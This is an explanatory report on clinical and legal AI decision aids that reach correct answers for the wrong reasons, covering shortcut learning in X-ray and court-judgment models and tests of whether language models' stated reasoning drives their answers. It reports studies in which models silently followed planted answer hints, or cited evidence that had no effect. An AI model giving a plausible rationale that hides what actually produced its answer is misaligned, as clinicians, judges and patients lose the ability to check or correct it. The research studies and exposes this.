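# Right Answers for the Wrong Reasons in AI Advice to Clinicians and Judges

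## What does it mean for advice to be right for the wrong reason?

A decision aid is software that gives a clinician or judge a recommendation, prediction or draft but leaves the final decision to them. It might mark a suspected tumour on a scan, estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, or draft a diagnosis or ruling. Many aids also display a rationale, which is a set of stated reasons for the recommendation, shown as text, a coloured overlay on an image or a list of weighted factors. Even a correct result may have depended on a different feature of the input, called the cue, though readers tend to take the rationale as an account of how the software reached its result.

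In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial language models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large microbe-filled cavities in his white blood cells. The correct choice is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. In one version of the test, the researchers added a line giving the answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is A." These hints raised the models' scores from 87–91% to 99–100%, turning a wrong answer into a right one for roughly one question in ten. The models also wrote a few sentences of reasoning for each answer. An automated search found no mention of the hints in that reasoning, though it could have missed a very subtle one. A doctor reading one of the changed answers would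 see the right diagnosis and an explanation for it, but would not learn that the hint had produced the answer.

In law, the stated reason is often a precedent. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave language models excerpts from US court decisions and asked them to choose which of five legal holdings filled a gap in the text and to name the authority they relied on. The models chose correctly in 73% to 83% of cases. The researchers then replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe", changing nothing else. Among the 24 excerpts that contained a recognisable case name, the chosen holding changed in 0% to 22%, depending on the model, so the identity of the precedent mostly made no difference. Sadhu and colleagues caution that the rest of the excerpt may have contained enough to settle the answer. The citation may therefore have been redundant, which is a milder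 fault than the model ignoring it.

An artificial example removes that doubt, because the researchers knew the law in full. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated a 1993 experiment on a fictional welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions, including one on age and one on distance from the hospital. Small neural networks learned from 2,400 invented claims and then decided about 99% of new ones correctly. But on claims where only the age condition or only the distance condition was in question, they did little better than chance. Bad claims in the training data typically failed about four conditions at once, so a network could spot them without learning all six. Software that printed the six conditions under each of these decisions would state the law correctly and nearly always give the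 right outcome, but it would misdescribe how the network reached it.

### Correct, plausible and faithful

A recommendation is correct when it matches the true diagnosis or the proper legal outcome, as far as anyone can establish it. Plausibility and faithfulness are properties of the rationale. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

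Experts can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but not its faithfulness, because a reader who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. They also reject the argument that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people make better decisions. A system could highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked.

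Researchers still conflate the two properties. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compares ten models on 300 cases from a South African public hospital. To score well for reasoning, a model's justification had to refer to the patient's data and closely match the reasoning of expert physicians. Scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a correlation of 0.85, and the study concludes that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". The correlation does not rule this out, because a model that reached its diagnosis by matching patterns and then wrote out the textbook case for it would also produce good justifications for right diagnoses and poor ones for wrong diagnoses.

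Something close to this does happen. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six standard sets of visual questions, three of them medical. Four leading models of the time kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and their reasoning described visual findings in images they had not been given. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the models' descriptions of real images.

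Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked a model about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, and had it list the concepts behind its answer. They then used ablation, removing one piece of the input or reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features, which the model had also listed, did not. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, because any summary loses information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

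If one sets degrees aside, a recommendation and its rationale can combine in four ways.

| | Faithful rationale | Unfaithful rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct recommendation** | The reader gets the right result and can see what produced it. | The reader gets the right result and a false account of what produced it. |
| **Wrong recommendation** | The reader can trace the error to the cue behind it. | The reader gets a wrong result, and the rationale directs attention away from the cause. |

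Advice is right for the wrong reason when a correct recommendation comes with an unfaithful rationale. This is hard to notice because a correct result gives nobody a reason to look further, whereas a wrong diagnosis may come to light in a later test and a wrong ruling on appeal. Ordinary scoring doesn't help either. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct diagnosis based on insufficient or misleading evidence can be a clinical hazard, yet a test that counts only correct answers may score it as highly as a sound one.

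An unfaithful explanation is worse when it is plausible, because a reader will at least hesitate over one that looks odd. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario".

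### Two neighbouring problems

People use similar phrases for two other faults, which need different remedies.

An aid's explanation can accurately reveal that it relied on a bad cue. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from CHAI, a British research hub on healthcare AI, includes a classifier that correctly identifies a brain cancer from a scan. ReX, a tool that looks for parts of an image sufficient to produce the classification, highlights the patient's eyeball. The classifier has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no medical or legal bearing on it. The highlighted eyeball is still a faithful rationale, and it gives a radiologist good reason to distrust the classifier.

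A rationale can also contain false statements. *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on patients assessed for rheumatoid arthritis. The best model was right about 95% of the time, yet specialists found about 68% of the reasoning incorrect, although they rated explanations for only ten patients. The specialists checked whether the reasoning was medically correct, not whether the model had relied on it. If a model did rely on the faulty reasoning, its rationale would be faithful but unsound. It is also possible for every statement in a rationale to be true even though none of them affected the result.

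Sadhu and colleagues explain that the same distinction applies to legal citations. A model may invent a precedent while its verdict still follows the authority that governs the case, or it may cite a real and relevant precedent on which its verdict does not depend. A clerk with access to a law database can catch the invented precedent, but the real one will pass that check even though the verdict does not depend on it.

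### How decision aids produce their reasons

Three kinds of aid matter most here: risk scores, image classifiers and language models.

A risk score turns recorded facts about a person, such as blood pressure or past convictions, into a number, often a probability. If the model is a short formula or a small decision tree, the reader can follow the calculation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with those too complex to read, for which developers need a secondary method to explain each output. Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, are feature attributions, which assign each input factor a share in the prediction.

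SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here, the "winnings" are the gap between the model's average output and its output for this person. Suppose a model gives the average patient a 10% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For this patient, low blood pressure alone would raise the risk to 20%, high blood lactate alone would raise it to 15%, and together they raise it to 40%. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted after lactate. SHAP credits it with the average, 17.5 points, which leaves 12.5 for lactate. With more factors, SHAP calculates or estimates the average over every possible order.

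Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a complex model's output for a single case by approximating the model with a simpler one. LIME generates altered copies of the input, records the complex model's output for each, and finds a weighted sum of a few factors that imitates those outputs. The factors with the largest weights become the explanation. For a text, LIME removes different words and measures how the predicted probability changes. This can reveal that a model relies on a bad cue. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a program that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 92.4% accuracy, and LIME helped to show that it depended on a quirk of the dataset. But the explanation is itself an estimate, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting it introduces its own uncertainty.

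An image classifier assigns a scan or photograph to a category. Its usual rationale is a heat map, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the output. Some methods make the map by working backwards through the network from the output to the pixels. Others cover parts of the image in turn and record how the output changes. Anyone with access to the classifier can check the map by erasure. If the map is faithful, deleting the areas it marks as most important should change the output, and deleting the least important areas should not.

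A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. The rationale it gives is usually a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before or with its answer.

Apart from the readable formula, all these rationales are produced separately from the recommendation, and nothing guarantees that the two agree. SHAP and LIME summarise a complicated calculation in a short list, and for some inputs the summary will not match the calculation. A text generator that learns from explanations written by people is trained to imitate them, whatever the model beside it is doing. Chain of thought is a less clear-cut case, because the reasoning comes before the answer and can influence it. However, the model has processed the whole case, including any hint, before it writes the first step, so the answer may already be settled and the steps may only justify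 it. Atakishiyev and colleagues therefore treat the faithfulness of a model's output to the reasoning shown to users as an open question.

An explanation built into a model may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers once treated attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask that built-in explanations face the same tests as those added afterwards.

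### What clinicians and judges do with reasons

Clinicians use reasons to decide what to check and what to do. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), one evaluator complained that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests, which left the advice "clinically unverified". Reasons also affect how a clinician understands the disease. CHAI describes an aid that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the main factor. The clinician may naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure and treat the case as urgent. That conclusion is justified only if the model has learned something clinically relevant and the tool has reported it faithfully.

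The clinician then applies the lesson to the next patient. Bolla and colleagues compare this danger to a medical student memorising that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in multiple-choice examinations but fail with a patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. A convincing rationale unrelated to the cue the model actually used could encourage the same kind of unsafe generalisation.

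Judges publish their reasons so that the parties can see why one side lost, the loser can decide whether to appeal, and the appeal court can look for errors of law. In many legal systems, later courts also follow those reasons. Steging and colleagues therefore hold that legal decision aids should reach correct decisions through a sound and transparent rationale. They consider explanations based on statistical correlation less suitable for law, because a court must deal with the specific circumstances of the case. If a judge adopts a draft written by software, the parties may argue on appeal about a cited authority that had no effect on the software's recommendation.

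Advice that is right for the wrong reason could cause several harms. A clinician might learn a false rule from a correct answer, or trust the aid with a patient in whom the hidden cue is missing or misleading. A hospital might move an aid with a good record to a new site where the cue no longer predicts anything. A defendant might contest the stated factor while the real one, which the law might forbid, stays hidden. After a run of correct results, everyone involved might conclude that the reasons need no checking.

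## How can a decision aid reach the right answer from the wrong evidence?

Most decision aids learn their cues from past cases. A developer collects thousands of X-rays or judgments and labels each one, for example as "pneumonia" or "violation". The software predicts the labels, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the software's internal weights to reduce the error until it predicts them well. The procedure responds only to the size of the error. If a metal marker at the edge of an X-ray predicts pneumonia as well as a shadow on the lung does, using either one will reduce the error. The marker is often easier to detect, so the software may learn to rely on it instead of the shadow. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

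*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem in software that predicts court judgments. It divides the text of a case into the facts that legally decide it and everything else, such as the grammar, the writer's habits or the defendant's sex. The two are correlated in past cases, so a model can fit the judgments using the facts, the other material or both. The paper lists 25 patterns of dependence that a model might learn. Eleven of them can minimise the training error, but only one matches the law, and which one the model learns depends partly on chance during training.

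Developers usually check a model on cases they held back from training. This catches overfitting, in which a model memorises its training cases and does badly on others. It doesn't catch a shortcut, because the held-back cases come from the same hospitals or courts and contain the same cue. The errors appear when clinicians or judges use the aid on cases unlike those its developers used, a change known as distribution shift.

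### Traces of treatment

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

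The project had also trained a system that produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. An aid that used the rule to decide who could go home would therefore have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

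The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, which would have made them look safe to send home. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but displayed it as a single weight that anyone could change.

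Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 of the project's patients to build a more accurate readable model. It adds up a separate risk curve for each of 46 factors, plus ten terms that combine two factors. Its AUC was 0.86, slightly better than the 0.84 of logistic regression on the same patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had produced no such rules.

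Some of the model's evidence came from clinicians' own judgement. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, an indicator of kidney function, had not been measured. Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, so a missing result was a sign that the doctor had already judged the patient to be healthy. An aid that relies on such a cue may predict well while adding little to what the clinician knows.

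Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics, so these records could not show how badly a model would do on those sent home. The asthma rule would even have improved the model's score when tested on patients held back from training. Whether the rule is a fault depends on how the model is used. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for a health insurer, which needs to forecast outcomes under usual care, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatment.

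Treatment can also leave a visible trace in an image. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can be life-threatening until a doctor inserts a tube called a chest drain. The patient is then usually in much less danger, but an X-ray taken with the drain in place may still be labelled "pneumothorax". In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

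The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published result for this type of model, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. Its alarms were correct 90% of the time with drains and 60% without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, the overall score mostly measured how well the network found already-treated patients. It did worse on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

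Lungs with drains might be easier to classify for another reason, such as a larger collapse, so the gap between the two groups does not prove that the network used the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides a better test. Earlier research had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women, and the share of patients with drains also differed by sex. The performance gap between the sexes was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the data by whether a drain was present. They concluded that the drain shortcut had caused a large part of the gap.

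The drain remains a standard test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds training sets in which 75% of the collapsed lungs have a drain, to test methods of removing the shortcut. One of its sources, the public CheXpert collection, has no labels for drains, so the researchers had to train another network to find them. A hospital checking its own software would have the same problem, because it cannot compare results with and without a cue that nobody has recorded.

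Testing at another hospital might not expose a shortcut either. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, point out that a shortcut based on common medical practice may work almost everywhere. Doctors in most hospitals drain collapsed lungs, so a model that detects the drain instead of the collapse could pass tests at many of them and still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

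### Traces of the hospital

Zech and colleagues' main study examined a cue that does vary between hospitals. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the labelling there was also more liberal.

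A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It reached 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on images from the NIH alone. The network was therefore much better at ranking patients from a mixture of the two hospitals than at ranking patients within either one.

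This can happen because the AUC measures how often a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai patient high risk and every NIH patient low risk. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so the model ranks about 73% of pairs correctly (0.91 × 0.80). In about 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. Its AUC is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on their test images.

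A network can easily learn to identify the source of an X-ray. One that the researchers trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It made particular use of the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but it could identify the source without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment or image compression could explain why so many regions were enough.

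To test whether a network would use the hospital as a cue, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. Each set contained 10,000 patients from each source, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from the same two sources | AUC on images from Indiana |
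|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but its results in Indiana were worse in all four unbalanced versions. This is strong evidence of a shortcut because the researchers controlled the link between hospital and disease. But the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

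The original network still had some use in Indiana, where its AUC of 0.815 was higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on data from only the NIH or only Mount Sinai. But the shortcut had inflated its score to 0.931 at the hospitals that supplied its training data, so a buyer relying on that score would have expected too much of the network elsewhere.

An aid built for a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished every portable X-ray taken on the wards from every one taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). When the researchers later looked through the images by hand, they discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

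The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of this problem. Few X-rays of infected patients were available at first, so developers often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. A network could then classify every image by recognising which collection it came from. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published an audit of such networks. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the networks still performed well on new images from the original collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent other hospitals.

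The team then used heat maps to look for the cues the models relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs and sometimes text, arrows or the corners of the image. Because a heat map can misrepresent what a model relies on, the team also edited the images. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that they swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on that text. DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

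In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) trained four types of network on infected patients from COVIDx, a widely used collection assembled from six online sources, and uninfected patients from a Spanish image bank. On new images with the same arrangement, the networks detected 84% to 94% of infections. When the sources were swapped, so that the infected patients came from the Spanish bank and the uninfected patients from COVIDx, the networks detected only 4% to 8%. That is close to the 0% expected from a network that recognised only which collection an image came from.

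When the infected patients in the training data came from Spain instead, the networks detected at least 98% of infections under the original arrangement and 42% to 80% after the swap. The shortcut was therefore weaker in that direction, or easier to combine with other evidence. Networks trained only on the Spanish bank, where the source gave no clue to whether a patient was infected, detected 59% to 71% of infections there and 57% to 72% in COVIDx. These rates are much lower than the 90% or more that many developers had reported, but they held up on new data.

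Dhont and colleagues also blacked out everything outside the lungs, which removed the text and markers. The networks trained on COVIDx did about as well on that collection as before, and most still did much worse on the Spanish one. The lung area must therefore have contained a cue too, probably a difference in contrast or noise. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this explanation, because it found that sharpness and contrast alone could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

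With everything outside the lungs blacked out, a heat map offered to explain an image classifier's answer could highlight only the lungs, where a radiologist would expect to see evidence of COVID-19. The map would look plausible even if the network were responding to the image's contrast, because a heat map can't show a cue such as contrast that has no specific location.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more X-rays does not necessarily help, because the new images may contain the same association. Janizek said that techniques for weakening a shortcut also fail when the association is perfect, as it is when every infected patient comes from one collection. Nothing in such data distinguishes the disease from the source.

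### The wording of judgments

In law, the shortcut may lie in how a court writes up its cases. The European Court of Human Rights hears individuals' complaints against states, and its published judgments include a section on the facts. Researchers have trained many models to predict from this section whether the court found a violation. Court staff draft the section while the case is under way but finalise it only after the court has decided, so its wording may reflect the outcome.

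*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found clues to the outcome that were unrelated to the merits in a dataset of about 11,000 cases. Roughly 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were complaints that the court had declared inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. The dataset labelled them "no violation", although the court had never considered their merits. The facts in these cases almost always begin with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, this information appears in an earlier section that the dataset leaves out. The word "represented", from the stock sentence, was therefore a strong clue to the outcome. The paragraph numbers were another, because they are lower in inadmissible cases, where no section precedes the facts.

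The researchers trained a network built on a language model for legal text. It scored 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two case outcomes equal weight. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the same network scored 51. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation also flipped the predictions of trained networks. A network retrained without paragraph numbers scored 83, so a high score did not require them. This does not show that the retrained network relied on the law, since other distractors remained in the text.

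To find them, the team trained simple decision trees to predict outcomes from individual words and short phrases. Oana Ichim, an expert on the court who was on the team, then picked out the words the trees had used that had no legal bearing. The list of distractors also included the length of the text and the state accused of the violation. Some states face certain complaints more often than others, but a judge may not decide a case on that basis.

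The team reduced the influence of these distractors by adversarial training. The main network converts each case into an internal representation, from which it predicts the outcome. A second network tries to guess a distractor, such as the accused state, from the same representation. The main network's training then minimises

outcome error − λ × distractor error,

where λ sets how much weight the distractor receives. The main network can lower this total by predicting the outcome better or by making the distractor harder to guess. Over time the representation should lose information about the distractor and keep what is useful for the outcome.

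The researchers judged the result by comparing the paragraphs that most influenced each network with those the expert had marked as relevant. For the original network, the overlap on test cases was 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing paragraphs at random. Removing the paragraph numbers and training against all the distractors raised the overlap to 34%, while macro-F1 hardly changed, at 82. On a harder task, predicting which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court had found violated, the overlap rose from 40% to 46%, against 37% for random choice. These gains are modest, the expert had marked only a small number of cases, and the measure of influence is an estimate. Still, the original network scored above 80 even though the paragraphs that most influenced it matched the expert's choices little better than chance.

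Chen and colleagues found examples in which a prediction depended on a single character or word. Removing a "[" from the text of one case changed the prediction of Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal documents, from no violation to violations of five articles. In another case, removing the word "the" added a predicted violation of Article 5, which protects the right to liberty. Neither change is legally relevant, and a clerk could make either by accident.

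How often this happens is less clear. According to the paper's text, Legal-BERT altered at least 14.40% of judgments, but in the results table, masking one word or punctuation mark changed the model's predictions about violated articles in only about 0.2% to 0.3% of trials. Longformer, a model designed for long documents, changed its predictions in about 8% of trials when a punctuation mark was masked. Chen and colleagues also report that punctuation marks and function words such as "the" were the main influences on Legal-BERT. This is weaker evidence than the changed predictions, because these are the most common elements of any English text.

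A model might avoid all these distractors and still not decide cases as a court does. Judges justify a decision by applying precedents or distinguishing them, which means explaining why a case with a different outcome does not govern the present one. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, tested whether models trained on European Court of Human Rights cases rely on the same precedents as the court. A model's only possible precedents are its training cases. Because removing each of more than 8,000 cases in turn and retraining the model every time would have taken too long, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a new case would change if one training case counted slightly more.

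They compared these estimates with the cases the judges had cited and a much larger group in which applicants had claimed violations of the same articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's ranking of the training cases matched the law's exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship. The highest correlation was 0.18, for cases in the larger group where the court had found the same violations. For the cases the judges had cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013. For distinguished precedents, none exceeded 0.02 in either group.

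More accurate models did not follow precedent more closely. The model with the best F1 score, 0.68, had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the one with the worst, 0.64, had 0.137. The comparison is limited because judges cite only some of the relevant cases and influence functions are approximate. One also can't tell from a low correlation what the model used instead. But it does mean that the judges' precedents, listed beside such a model's prediction, would poorly explain how the model reached it.

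### Answer options and missing images

Those networks learned one task from one collection of cases. A general language model learns from a vast range of text, which may not include a particular hospital's records. It can still use shortcuts, because the wording of a test question can help identify the answer. Afolabi and colleagues deliberately included such a cue in their test, in the form of a hint. Ordinary multiple-choice questions may contain unintentional cues.

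In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical questions with "None of the other answers". The patient's symptoms and the wrong options stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the diagnosis should have rejected the wrong options and chosen the new one. Accuracy fell, which suggests that some of the original correct answers had depended on recognising a familiar option.

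The models may also have done worse because choosing "None of the other answers" requires ruling out every alternative, which is harder than choosing the best of several. Or they may have learned from other examinations that this option is rarely correct. The fall therefore shows that the models' success depended on the format of the question, but it does not establish that they had matched patterns instead of reasoning. This dependence matters to clinicians either way, because they must diagnose patients without a list of options that includes the right diagnosis.

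Questions about medical images can have the same weakness, which makes a high score poor evidence that a model can read a scan. The models tested by Asadi and colleagues kept most of their accuracy when the images were missing, so they must often have answered from the wording of the questions and options alone.

Averages can hide further failures in models that do use the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that performance on chest X-rays could drop sharply for particular findings. Such a drop need not come from a shortcut, since a model may never have learned to recognise the finding. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so differences between the patients could not explain the results. They also repeated their main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each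 collapsed lung. The labels in the older public collection came from written reports, and some of its positive images showed patients after treatment.

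## Do the reasons that medical language models state drive their answers?

When a language model answers from the wording of a question, a clinician could learn this from its written reasons, but only if they include what influenced the answer. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's internal calculations, so researchers remove a finding that the model cited, edit the question or the reasoning, or add a hint, and then ask again. The medical evidence comes from these tests. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade clinical reasoning, found no clinical study that had compared a model's internal workings with its stated reasons.

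### What doctors found by reading the reasons

Earlier studies asked experts to read the reasons. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right answer in 81.6% of them, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference sources. But physicians found flaws in the rationales for 35.5% of its correct answers, mostly in the description of the image. In one case the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

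The number of flaws found depended partly on which physician judged the rationale. Only one physician judged each rationale, and physicians found more flaws in specialties where they answered more of the quizzes correctly themselves.

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic studied real records instead of quizzes in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*. GPT-4 gave 822 responses to questions about 24 consultation notes for prostate cancer. Reviewers found errors in 23.1% of the responses and reasoning errors in 19.7%. Their categories included "premature closure", in which the model reaches an appropriate answer without enough evidence. More often, though, bad reasoning came with bad advice. Recommendations with reasoning errors departed from cancer guidelines more often, and clinicians rated them as less safe. Newer models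 have long since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4V, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Both studies tested whether the reasoning was sound, not whether the model had relied on it. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tried to detect unfaithful reasoning by reading the models' responses. Three small models sorted intensive-care patients by the type of breathing support they had received. Two reviewers searched the correct answers for mistakes that the model had corrected without saying so and for illogical jumps to the conclusion. They found such faults in all three models but generally agreed poorly on which responses contained them.

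### Removing the findings a model cites

Ablation does not depend on a reader's impression. Bolla and colleagues gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US licensing examination and had each model cite five clinical concepts behind its answer. They deleted the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The score for each question was

number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ number of concepts cited.

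Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary in this sense.

The case of the newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate shows how the score works. She also had a small jaw, and her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the finding that further evaluation would most likely reveal. It chose low parathyroid hormone, a feature of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome.

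| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual facial features | Unchanged | Not necessary |
| Heart defect | Changed | Necessary |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Not necessary |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Necessary |
| Hypoparathyroidism (too little parathyroid hormone) | Changed | Necessary |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score was 0.60. But it is unclear how the researchers could have removed the last two concepts, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone. The case description printed in the paper lists signs of DiGeorge syndrome but never names it. Low parathyroid hormone appears only among the answer options, and deleting the option the model had chosen would force its answer to change. The paper does not explain what the researchers deleted in such cases. Counting only the three concepts in the description,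 the score falls to 0.33.

If nothing was deleted, the answer may have changed by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This answer was unstable. The researchers had the question reworded in three ways, with instructions to keep every clinical detail, and GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one of the reworded versions.

Chance could affect the answers to the other questions too. Bolla and colleagues also asked each question ten times with nothing removed, which gives a rough idea of how often answers change by chance.

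| Model | Runs that departed from the usual answer, with nothing removed | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

Chance could account for nearly all of the changes in OpenBioLLM's answers, but few of those in MedGemma's. The comparison is approximate because the paper does not state whether the models' answers could vary as freely in the removal test as in the repeated runs.

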